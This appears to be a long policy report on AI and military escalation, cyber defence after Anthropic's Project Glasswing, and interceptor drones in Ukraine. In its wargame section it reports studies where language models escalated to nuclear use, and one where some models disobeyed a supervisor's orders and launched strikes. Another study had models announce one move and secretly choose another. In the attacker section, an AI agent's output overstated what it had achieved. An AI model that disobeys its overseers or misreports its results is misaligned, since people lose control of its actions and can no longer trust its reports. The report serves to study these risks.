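Several research groups have studied how AI might affect escalation by having language models play national leaders. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. In each simulation, one model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. Some simulations began peacefully, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

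All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly and unpredictably. The simulated nations tended to build up their forces against one another, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. The models are long obsolete, but newer ones with better reasoning have done similar things. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, including o1 and Claude 3.5, in which some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes.

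In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and showed the change only to that model.

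In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level Payne labels tactical nuclear use, which means using nuclear weapons on the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing other extreme options. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

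The 95% figure may overstate the share of games with actual nuclear use. Payne counts every move at or above the tactical level, and some of the higher options are threats. A side that went straight to threatening a strategic strike would be counted even if it never fired anything.

The rules and scenarios also pushed the models to escalate. Some scenarios described an opportunity that might not come again, and others set a deadline at which the side that was behind lost for good. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

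In a much larger study, models chose nuclear options less often. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. In 76 of its scenarios, a model advised a named nuclear-armed state on how far to escalate. It could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model, and using them in under 2%.

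The study's findings about consistency are more worrying. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. On the escalation questions, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of the questions a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not see this variation. The advice also differed by country. Averaged over the models, the rate of nuclear threats and use was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that difference may be sensible, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

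The language of the prompt can affect whether a model launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons and the enemy could not retaliate. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs in every language. The test was very artificial. The models were told that they were playing a board game and that their leaders expected to win. Launching guaranteed victory, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Touchent chose the game format partly because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

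All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2. It launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs and reached the tactical level or higher in 64% of its appearances in Payne's tournament, but recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers to Jensen and colleagues. Each game's rules evidently had a large effect on the results, so these rates are poor estimates of the chance that a model would recommend nuclear war in a real crisis. The experiments are better evidence that a model's advice can change with a deadline, a translation or a second attempt at the same question.

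### What would human commanders do?

When a language model drafts the options or summarises the intelligence, a tired official may accept its framing. This is a more likely danger than a government letting a model decide on war. No government has announced that it will do that, and Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

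These experiments can't measure that danger, because no human reads the advice and decides whether to take it. Most also lack a human comparison, so it isn't clear that people would have played more cautiously. A 2024 simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did compare models with national security experts, and according to Payne the models were significantly more aggressive. But Rivera and colleagues cite research on wargames played well before language models existed, in which heavily computerised games led to nuclear use more often. Part of the aggression may therefore come from reducing war to a list of moves and scores.

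Research on people who use military software is more mixed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, tried to identify a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries.

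This suggests training helps, although the cadets had also volunteered and were answering a survey that took about 12 minutes. An officer facing an apparent missile attack is in a very different position. Kahn and colleagues also cite a finding that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate, because they stop checking it. Better models could therefore make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. The outdated target record at Minab, which some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag, is the sort of error they have in mind.

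People can also trust a machine too little. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A rule that a human must always decide would not have prevented the attack.

### Could wider spread make war less likely?

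There is a serious argument that wider spread could help stability. In the game above, restraint depends heavily on *A*, the payoff to a state that is fast when its rival isn't. If a rival can obtain a similar model within months, being first is worth less, so *A* falls and a prisoner's dilemma can become a coordination problem. By this argument, the open-weight models that trail the frontier by about four months are stabilising because they limit how far ahead anyone can get.

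However, a rival with the same language model but no system like Maven would still be slower. Cheap models could even raise *A* for a while if countries that already have good sensors and networks gain the most from them.

Wider spread might also improve warning. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, makes a version of this argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could reason and plan across most fields. Her essay appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. She argues that crises escalate mainly because leaders misread one another, and that advanced AI could help them forecast how a rival will react to a blockade or a troop movement. If both sides used similar tools, their expectations might converge. She sees the long period of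 uncertainty before such systems arrive as the dangerous time, and argues that moving through it quickly and openly would be safer.

Payne's games offer some evidence, most of it discouraging. In games without deadlines, the models often predicted their opponents well but missed the sudden escalations that mattered most. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated empty threats might conceal a real attack, predicted another threat anyway, and lost when all-out nuclear war followed. Having the same model on both sides didn't guarantee restraint either. When Claude played itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, whereas two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns in an alliance crisis without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games, but they suggest that using the same model on both sides would calm a crisis only if that model tended not to escalate.

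Kreps also assumes that governments can observe one another's progress, for example through published test results or the size of data centres. She admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its capabilities loses out if its rival does not. Her argument supports transparency more strongly than speed, because a fast race in secret would leave governments just as uncertain and give them less time to correct their mistakes.

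The claim that AI strengthens deterrence by weaker states has the least direct evidence. It is plausible for conventional war. Ukraine's naval drones made it dangerous for a much larger fleet to operate near its coast, and a small state with better warning could disperse its aircraft before an attack. But these defences depend more on drones and sensors than on chatbots. A weak state that fears losing its forces in the first hour may also adopt automated responses that leave almost no time to check a warning, which would make it harder to attack but more likely to start a war by mistake.

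Nuclear deterrence is probably more robust. In the same collection, James Fearon of Stanford argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or block its retaliation. The defender can use decoys, move weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks, and the attacker can't rehearse the operation under real conditions. If he is right, the incentive to strike first stays small between well-armed nuclear powers. His argument is less reassuring for states with small or exposed arsenals. He also expects AI to help small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons, which would be a serious harm from wider spread even if great powers stayed at peace.

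### Would rivals attack a state with a monopoly?

Keeping the most powerful AI in one country might be dangerous too, because others could attack before that country pulled too far ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that a state close to building AI far more capable than people would threaten its rivals' survival, so those rivals would sabotage the project. The rivals might start with cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. The three writers expected this threat to deter any state from trying for a monopoly. They called the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.

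One problem with the analogy is that nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable attack, whereas sabotage of this kind would have to come beforehand, based on a guess about what a rival's next model could do. Kreps observes that AI progress lacks visible indicators such as missile counts, so a government could attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Sabotage may also fail, because developers can keep copies of their weights and code in several places. And the country whose data centre is destroyed may retaliate.

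Karl Mueller, who writes about preventive attacks in the same collection, points out that a state can try to deter such attacks by threatening to retaliate, but may not know who carried out a cyberattack or an assassination. He also stresses that leaders act on what they believe. If Fearon is right that AI can't cancel nuclear deterrence, a nuclear-armed state doesn't need to attack a country that leads in AI to survive. Its leaders might still order an attack if their generals told them their missiles would soon be useless.

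This argument supports competition only if the competitors are in different countries. Having three American companies at the frontier gives the Chinese government little reason to feel reassured, since the US government could use the work of all three. Chinese models a few months behind the frontier do more to reduce the fear of a monopoly. They also make sabotage less attractive, because destroying one laboratory's work would delay the frontier for months at most. The fear could return if a lead of a few months became decisive, for example because AI had begun to speed up its own development.

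### Is there an AI arms race?

In CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, the former Army Ranger cited earlier, argues that countries are clearly competing over military AI, but not in an arms race as traditionally defined. AI is a general-purpose technology, and much of the contest is about adopting it across whole economies, which a country can do without threatening anyone. He compares it to industrialisation. Between 1830 and 1890, income per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose by only 7% in Russia, and military power followed.

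Scharre nevertheless worries that widespread military AI will make wars faster, more violent and harder to end, with less human control. He also warns that governments which believe they are in a race may cut corners on testing and field systems that fail, causing unintended escalation. Scharre wrote this before ChatGPT existed, and governments have bought a great deal of military AI since. But his distinction is still useful, because a treaty that counts weapons can't do much about a general-purpose technology, whereas better testing can prevent accidents whether or not there is a race.

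The label can also change behaviour. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) describes how American officials and AI companies use the idea of a race with China to argue against safety rules. He thinks the argument is self-defeating because leads disappear too quickly to be worth the risk. By his figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the game above, talk of a race lowers each state's estimate of *p*, the chance that its rival will hold back. If the estimate falls far enough, going fast becomes the sensible choice even for a government that would have preferred restraint.

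There is some evidence that competition already shortens testing at AI companies. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in the 2025 collection that leading developers typically gave outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that more efficient testing explains part of the change. Armed forces publish much less about how long they test their systems, so outsiders can't tell whether competition is shortening their testing too.

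## Has frontier AI helped cyber defenders more than attackers?

Cyber security is the best-measured test of whether generative AI favours defence. Attackers and defenders search the same programs for the same mistakes, and whoever finds one can repair or exploit it. Both activities leave public records. When a company discloses a flaw in its software, it normally gets a number in an international list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and other catalogues record the flaws that attackers have used. There are no similar public records for military planning or targeting software.

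Slayton (2017) argued in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* that a military can stay ready to attack by concentrating on defensive work, because the two need similar skills. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists many advantages on each side that don't depend on skill. Attackers choose the target and the moment and need only one success, while defenders have to keep services running and deal with more bureaucracy. But attackers need time, have to get through every layer of defence, and are outnumbered by defenders. These lists don't show which side gains when both get better tools.

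### What happens when both sides search harder?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, gave a simple model of this. A program contains *N* flaws. The defender finds *D* of them and the attacker finds *A*, each at random and independently of the other. The defender has missed any given flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so the attacker can expect to know about *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* flaws that the defender doesn't. With ten flaws and equal effort, the results are:

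| Flaws each side finds | Chance that the defender missed a given flaw | Flaws only the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and then help the defender. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), this is because an attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has only a finite number of flaws.

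It also matters who gets the better tool first. If the defender finds eight flaws while the attacker still finds two, there are on average only 0.4 flaws that only the attacker knows about. If the attacker gets the tool first, that number is 6.4. When both have it, the number is 1.6, the same as when neither did. In this example, getting the tool first helps the defender a lot, but the benefit lasts only if the defender fixes the flaws it found before the attacker gets the tool too.

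The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the extreme case, where both find the same five, the attacker has no secret flaws instead of 2.5. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. A vendor that repairs eight of ten flaws and then ships an update with six new ones is back to eight. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expected automation to favour defenders decisively only if defenders could find most of the flaws in their software faster than programmers introduced new ones. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in major software, so it's hard to say where on this curve the world is now.

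Finding a flaw is also only one step in an attack. If an intruder has to get past several independent checks, each of which stops nine attempts in ten, adding one more would cancel out a tenfold increase in attempts. This is better news for a bank with many layers of defence than for a small hospital with one.

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops with 43 experts on other online threats, such as scams and extremism. These experts expected a similar sequence, with attackers benefiting first and defenders later.

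### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. The twelve launch partners included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Cisco and Anthropic itself, and many had already been using the model for several weeks. IBM joined in May. Anthropic did not release the model to the public, and its existing terms excluded companies controlled from China or Russia.

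*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a working paper from Queen Mary University of London, uses this unequal access to estimate the model's effect. Its main comparison is how much faster disclosures grew at those 13 large American organisations than at 267 Chinese firms, from six months before the launch to six months after. If disclosures would otherwise have grown at the same rate in both groups, the difference is the effect of access.

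Disclosures by the Glasswing firms rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 more a month for a firm that had been disclosing 29. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, meaning those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose to about two and a half times their earlier level. Disclosures of flaws that an outsider could exploit remotely without a password roughly doubled.

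The increase included both errors that a machine can easily confirm, such as a program crashing when it reads the wrong part of memory, and flaws that require an understanding of how the software should behave, such as missing permission checks. The two kinds rose by about the same amount.

Disclosures of flaws that had waited over three months for publication did not change, while disclosures of flaws that had waited less time rose sharply, so the firms don't seem to have been publishing a backlog of old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22.

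Mosk found no sign that finding more flaws had overwhelmed the engineers who fix them. Vendors were as quick as before to repair flaws that researchers reported to them through the Zero Day Initiative, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The teams that maintain versions of Linux still issued fixes a median of one day after publication. However, these measures cover only flaws that were fixed and disclosed, so they would miss a growing backlog of unrepaired ones.

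Outside researchers also changed where they looked for flaws. Software companies pay them "bug bounties" for reporting flaws, but they now had to compete with companies using Mythos. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. Those who had previously worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. They were just as likely to remain active. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached companies without the model.

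The shift is smaller than the percentages make it look. For the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing firms' code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw in that code every two years. Some of the decline may also be part of a drift that began in 2025.

### How much of the increase was due to Mythos?

Anthropic's partners, which it did not choose at random, are among the world's largest software producers, whereas even the 27 Chinese firms that Mosk identified by name averaged only five disclosures a month before the launch. Chinese vendors also face stricter rules, including a duty to report flaws to a ministry within two days. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened disclosure around the launch and found none, but flaws that the authorities kept out of every database would not appear in public data.

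When the Glasswing firms are compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, the estimated rise in their disclosures falls from 120% to about 40% and becomes less certain. This comparison stops in May, before the months when disclosures were highest, because Anthropic gave the model to about 150 more organisations in June and some of the 26 may have been among them. Even so, part of the 120% rise probably reflects things that American and other non-Chinese firms had in common, including access to good commercial models.

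Mosk tried to separate the effect of Mythos from that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic sold publicly from February 2026 but not to Chinese firms. In this analysis, access to Mythos raised disclosures by about 63%, and the Glasswing firms' disclosures had already risen by about 57% relative to those of the Chinese firms from February. Opus can't account for all of that 57%, because some partners were already using Mythos in March.

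The credits for individual flaws show a similar pattern. The average Glasswing firm published about 4 internally discovered flaws a month before it had access to Mythos and 32 afterwards, which is the most direct evidence that the model helped. But reports from outsiders, who did not have the model, rose from about 18 a month to 54 and accounted for more of the total increase. Most of the additional reports came from people who had not been credited with any flaw in 2024. They may well have been using ordinary commercial models, although Mosk doesn't test this.

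So Mythos probably gave its users a substantial advantage, but it wasn't the only reason disclosures rose so sharply. Some of the gain may have come from models that companies were selling to almost anyone, which matters for the argument about competition.

### Did attackers exploit fewer flaws?

Mosk finds that before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. After the launch, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms, or about two thirds. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the result does not show that attacks fell by two thirds.

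The larger number of disclosures would explain most or all of the fall even if no attacks were prevented. If the firms had disclosed 10,000 flaws and attackers had exploited 142 of them, the share exploited would be 1.42%. If the firms had disclosed 2.2 times as many and attackers had still exploited 142, the share would be 0.65%. That drop of 0.77 points is 84% of the 0.92 points that Mosk measured.

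Even this probably understates the effect. The 2.2-fold increase weights every firm equally, but the share exploited depends mainly on the firms with the most flaws, such as Microsoft and Google. The paper's alternative estimate, which gives those firms more weight, is an increase of about 3.1-fold. With that increase, the extra disclosures alone would lower the share by 0.96 points, slightly more than the fall Mosk observed.

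Mosk reaches the same conclusion and attributes the lower share to dilution. The finding is still useful because every disclosure alerts attackers to a flaw that some users have not yet fixed, so doubling disclosures could have led to many more attacks. There is no evidence that it did, even though the number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds.

The statistical evidence is fairly weak, however. The fall within one month is statistically significant compared with Chinese firms but not with the 26 large non-Chinese firms, while the fall within three months is significant compared with the non-Chinese firms but not the Chinese ones. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". Security researchers also detect attacks on Chinese products a median of 175 days after disclosure, compared with the day of disclosure for Glasswing firms. Only eight flaws in Chinese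 products in the main period were known to have been exploited within three months.

Mosk therefore used the 26 non-Chinese firms to study the number of exploited flaws. The Glasswing firms had about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months, both before and after the launch. Judging by the published standard errors, the true effect on this number could be anything from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of about 40%. Mosk says the counts rule out a doubling of attacks, but the margin of error for the one-month window includes a doubling.

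The share of Glasswing flaws that were zero-days, meaning that attackers were already exploiting them when they became public, fell by about 70%. This fall is also hard to interpret, because companies often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw they find by scanning their own code is usually one that nobody is exploiting. Adding thousands of scanned flaws therefore lowers the share even if the number of zero-days stays the same.

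The number of zero-days should eventually fall if defenders are finding flaws before attackers can use them, but it hasn't yet. Mosk argues that it may be too early to see a fall, because before the launch attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. The Glasswing firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large improvement would be hard to detect in half a year.

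The paper also doesn't show whether anyone installed the fixes. Many organisations take months to update their computers, and a fix on Microsoft's website doesn't protect a ministry that hasn't installed it.

### How long does a head start last?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how quickly their hacking abilities are improving. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with eight months in its previous estimate. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

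One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mosk gives AISI's first results for Mythos, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives the later ones.

| Model | Result on the 32-step attack |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 steps on average |
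| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 22 steps on average, with 3 of 10 attempts completing all 32 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts completed |
| Newer version of Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts completed |

The newer version of Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be harder to break into.

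OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Glasswing. GPT-5.5 completed as many attacks as the first version of Mythos, although Mythos remained clearly better at writing working exploits. OpenAI also restricted high-risk cyber uses and offered a less restricted version only to vetted security professionals, so a second developer doesn't necessarily help attackers. It can give more defenders a good tool, but it also gives attackers another set of restrictions to try to get around.

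Open-weight models are a more serious challenge to the head start, because their users can remove the restrictions. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that they trailed the frontier by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On longer simulated attacks, it was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

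Open models were also cheaper to use. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far in each attempt.

The gap was wider for the hardest exploits. The British and American governments' testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI (2026), assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly behind the newest frontier models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it scored 32% on a test of exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest models achieved the most difficult goal, running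 their own code, in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none.

In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular found a smaller gap on a different test. Kimi K3 solved some long attack scenarios of a kind that closed models had first solved only a few months earlier. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos, an open model of similar ability would have been due between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

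A worked example shows why a few months can matter so much. Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get people to install the fix. The Zero Day Initiative data in Mosk's paper imply that, before the launch, Glasswing firms typically took about 110 days to fix a reported flaw. Assume, for illustration, that finding the flaw takes another month (30 days) and that, once the fix is out, users install it each month on half of the machines that still lack it.

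| Head start | Time left after finding and fixing | Machines protected when attackers get a similar model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | None, since the fix is 20 days late | 0% |
| 5 months | 10 days | 21% |
| 7 months | 70 days | 80% |
| 10 months | 160 days | 98% |

On these assumptions, the head start would protect no machines at AISI's lower estimate and 80% at its upper estimate. If vendors halved their fixing time to 55 days, a four-month head start would protect 55% of machines. Fixing flaws that quickly may be realistic in urgent cases, since research cited by Mosk found that vendors take a median of nine days to patch a flaw after detecting an attack that uses it.

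In practice, a company can repair its own cloud service without waiting for customers to install anything. Attackers need time to search for flaws after they get a model, but they can also study a published fix to learn what it repaired, which puts unpatched machines at risk sooner.

The example also follows only one flaw, while vendors have thousands. Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's estimate of about 36 extra disclosures per firm implies roughly 470 a month for the whole group, so publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. From June to September the firms disclosed about 1,900 flaws a month, roughly 1,550 more than before the launch. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about six and a half months. In either case, many of the flaws could still be unpatched when attackers get similar tools.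 The comparison is rough, because the 10,000 include flaws in open-source software and probably some found by other organisations.

### What does this imply for competition?

Mosk's study supports restricted access more directly than it supports competition. It compares firms that had Mythos with firms that did not, so it can't show whether rivalry led Anthropic to build the model sooner. Mosk reports that Anthropic did not train Mythos for hacking. The ability emerged from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, which AI companies want for commercial reasons, so competition may well have made it appear sooner. But the firms with Mythos benefited from having it before attackers did, and Anthropic's rivals shorten that period when they release similar models openly.

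One drawback of restricting access is that organisations outside the programme had to rely on weaker tools. Giving Microsoft a longer head start also makes small software companies wait longer for better ones. Before the launch, Oracle, which wasn't a launch partner, disclosed about 28 flaws a month. From June to September, it disclosed more than 700 a month. It's not clear whether Oracle had joined Glasswing by then or was using other models, but the increase suggests that a company left out of the first group had many flaws to find.

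The excluded countries may also see the programme as a threat. American firms found and removed flaws with a tool that Chinese and Russian firms could not use, which is a mild form of the security dilemma. The remaining flaws also endanger other countries. According to Mosk, the Chinese products that attackers exploit are mostly routers and cameras, which they add to large networks of infected devices. Attackers can use a weak router in one country to help attack a hospital in another.

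### What attackers have done with AI

Reports of state-linked hacking show that attackers also benefit from commercial models. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used the company's coding agent to target about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, people made a few important decisions, and a small number of the intrusions succeeded. The model's output also overstated what it had achieved, for example by including passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

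In an earlier case, in July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described malicious software that used one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models to generate commands. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The attackers reached the model through an American hosting service, which could have blocked them, but they could then have run their own copy. This is a clear example of open competition giving a state-linked group a tool that its developer couldn't take back, although a human hacker could easily have written the few commands it generated.

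These accounts, like Anthropic's 2026 misuse reports and the international report by Bengio and colleagues, show that attackers are using the models, but not how much more damage the attackers do as a result. The accounts also come mainly from companies that can see what happens on their own servers, so a skilled group running an open model on private machines would rarely appear in them.

Mosk's count of exploited flaws would miss much of this activity too. Hackers can use AI to write convincing emails, sort stolen documents or move through a network with stolen passwords, none of which requires a newly discovered flaw. Defenders' gains are better documented, partly because defenders publish their successes and attackers don't. The evidence supports an advantage for large software companies that got Mythos early, but not for the many organisations that patch slowly, or for the period after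 attackers obtain comparable models.

### A competition designed for defence

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried to direct competition towards fixing software flaws. Its two-year AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, offered millions of dollars to teams whose systems could find and repair flaws without human help. The teams built these systems around commercial language models, with support from companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

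DARPA reported that the seven finalists together found 54 (77%) of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used open-source programs, and repaired 43 (61%). In the semi-final a year earlier, teams found 37% and repaired 25%. The finalists also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Each task cost about $152 on average. Team Atlanta, led by researchers from Georgia Tech, won the first prize of $4 million.

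Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that have survived years of inspection, and some of the improvement between the semi-final and the final could reflect differences between the two tests. But the contest rewarded working repairs as well as discoveries. The ordinary market is weaker at rewarding repairs, because bug bounties pay outsiders for reports, while the vendor has to pay for the fix and users have to install it.

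DARPA also arranged for the finalists to publish their systems as open-source software. A volunteer who maintains a small but important program can therefore use the same tools as a large company, but attackers can download them too. On balance, the release probably helps programs whose maintainers had no such tools before, provided those maintainers have time to review the repairs.

The teams competed to build tools on top of frontier models, and DARPA could have run the same contest with models from a single supplier. So the result is good evidence that prizes can speed up defensive work, but little evidence about whether defence needs several companies competing to build the most capable model.

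## Does AI favour defenders against drones and missiles?

A software company can copy a fix to every machine at almost no cost. Air defence is harder, because defenders have to get a physical interceptor to the right place at the right time for each incoming drone. The best evidence comes from Ukraine, which has shot down thousands of Russian attack drones with small drones of its own.

### What AI does in an interception

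An interception has four steps:

1. Sensors, mainly radar, detect the incoming aircraft. The software is signal processing, which is decades older than chatbots.
2. Crews or software classify it, for example as an attack drone, a decoy or a friendly aircraft. Speed and flight path help, as does image recognition once a camera can see it.
3. Somebody assigns an interceptor. Matching weapons to targets is an optimisation problem, and programs can solve it without understanding language.
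4. A pilot or a program guides the interceptor to the target. Radar directions bring it to within a few hundred metres, and a camera covers the rest.

The last step has attracted the most new research. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small interceptor plane that steers itself using a camera and a cheap hobby computer, the Raspberry Pi. An image-recognition program draws a box around the target. If the target's real width is known, its distance can be estimated from the width of the box. With their camera, a drone 2.5 metres across would be about 28 pixels wide at 100 metres and only 9 at 300 metres. A filter smooths the noisy distance estimates. A small neural network, trained by trial and error in a simulator, then sets the throttle and control surfaces.

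The plane intercepted manoeuvring targets in real flights, and in simulation the network beat two classical guidance methods under most conditions. But the target was the same model of aircraft as the interceptor, so the tests didn't include a faster target. This step doesn't require learning either, since *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters* (2026) uses a guidance law that engineers worked out by hand. *Project SCOUT* (2026) describes a similar chain of detection, tracking, filtering and flight commands, all running on the drone.

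None of these systems uses a generative model. A language model might let staff at a command post ask in plain English what their radar shows, as Claude did for analysts using Maven, but a crew with a minute to act has little time to type questions.

Even the older kinds of AI explain only part of Ukraine's record, because human pilots still fly most interceptors through the final approach, according to van Hamersveld and colleagues. This may be changing. Богапов (2026), in *ШI-перехоплення*, reports that a system from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, automates 95% of an interception and passed its first combat trials near Kharkiv. That figure doesn't measure how often the system hits its target.

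### Ukraine's record in 2025 and 2026

Russia's main long-range attack drone has been the Shahed, a propeller-driven Iranian design that dives into its target and explodes. Ukraine's military was receiving nearly 950 interceptor drones a day in December 2025, according to ArmyInform's *Almost 950 per day* (2025), and over 1,500 a day by January, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian troops now receive over 1,500 interceptor drones per day* (2026). By late April, it had received twice as many in 2026 as in all of 2025, according to the defence minister in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine doubled all of 2025’s interceptor drones in just four months* (2026).

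Ukraine's interceptor drones account for many of its air-defence kills. One model, the P1-Sun, shot down more than 3,000 Shaheds in the first months of 2026, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian P1-Sun drones down 3,000-plus Shaheds in 2026* (2026). Ukraine's commander-in-chief credited interceptor drones with over 70% of the Shaheds shot down around Kyiv in February, according to C4ISRNET's *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Their share of all air-defence kills is lower, at 30%, according to *Ukraine's interceptor drones now account for 30% of air defense kills*, from the state-run outlet UNITED24 Media.

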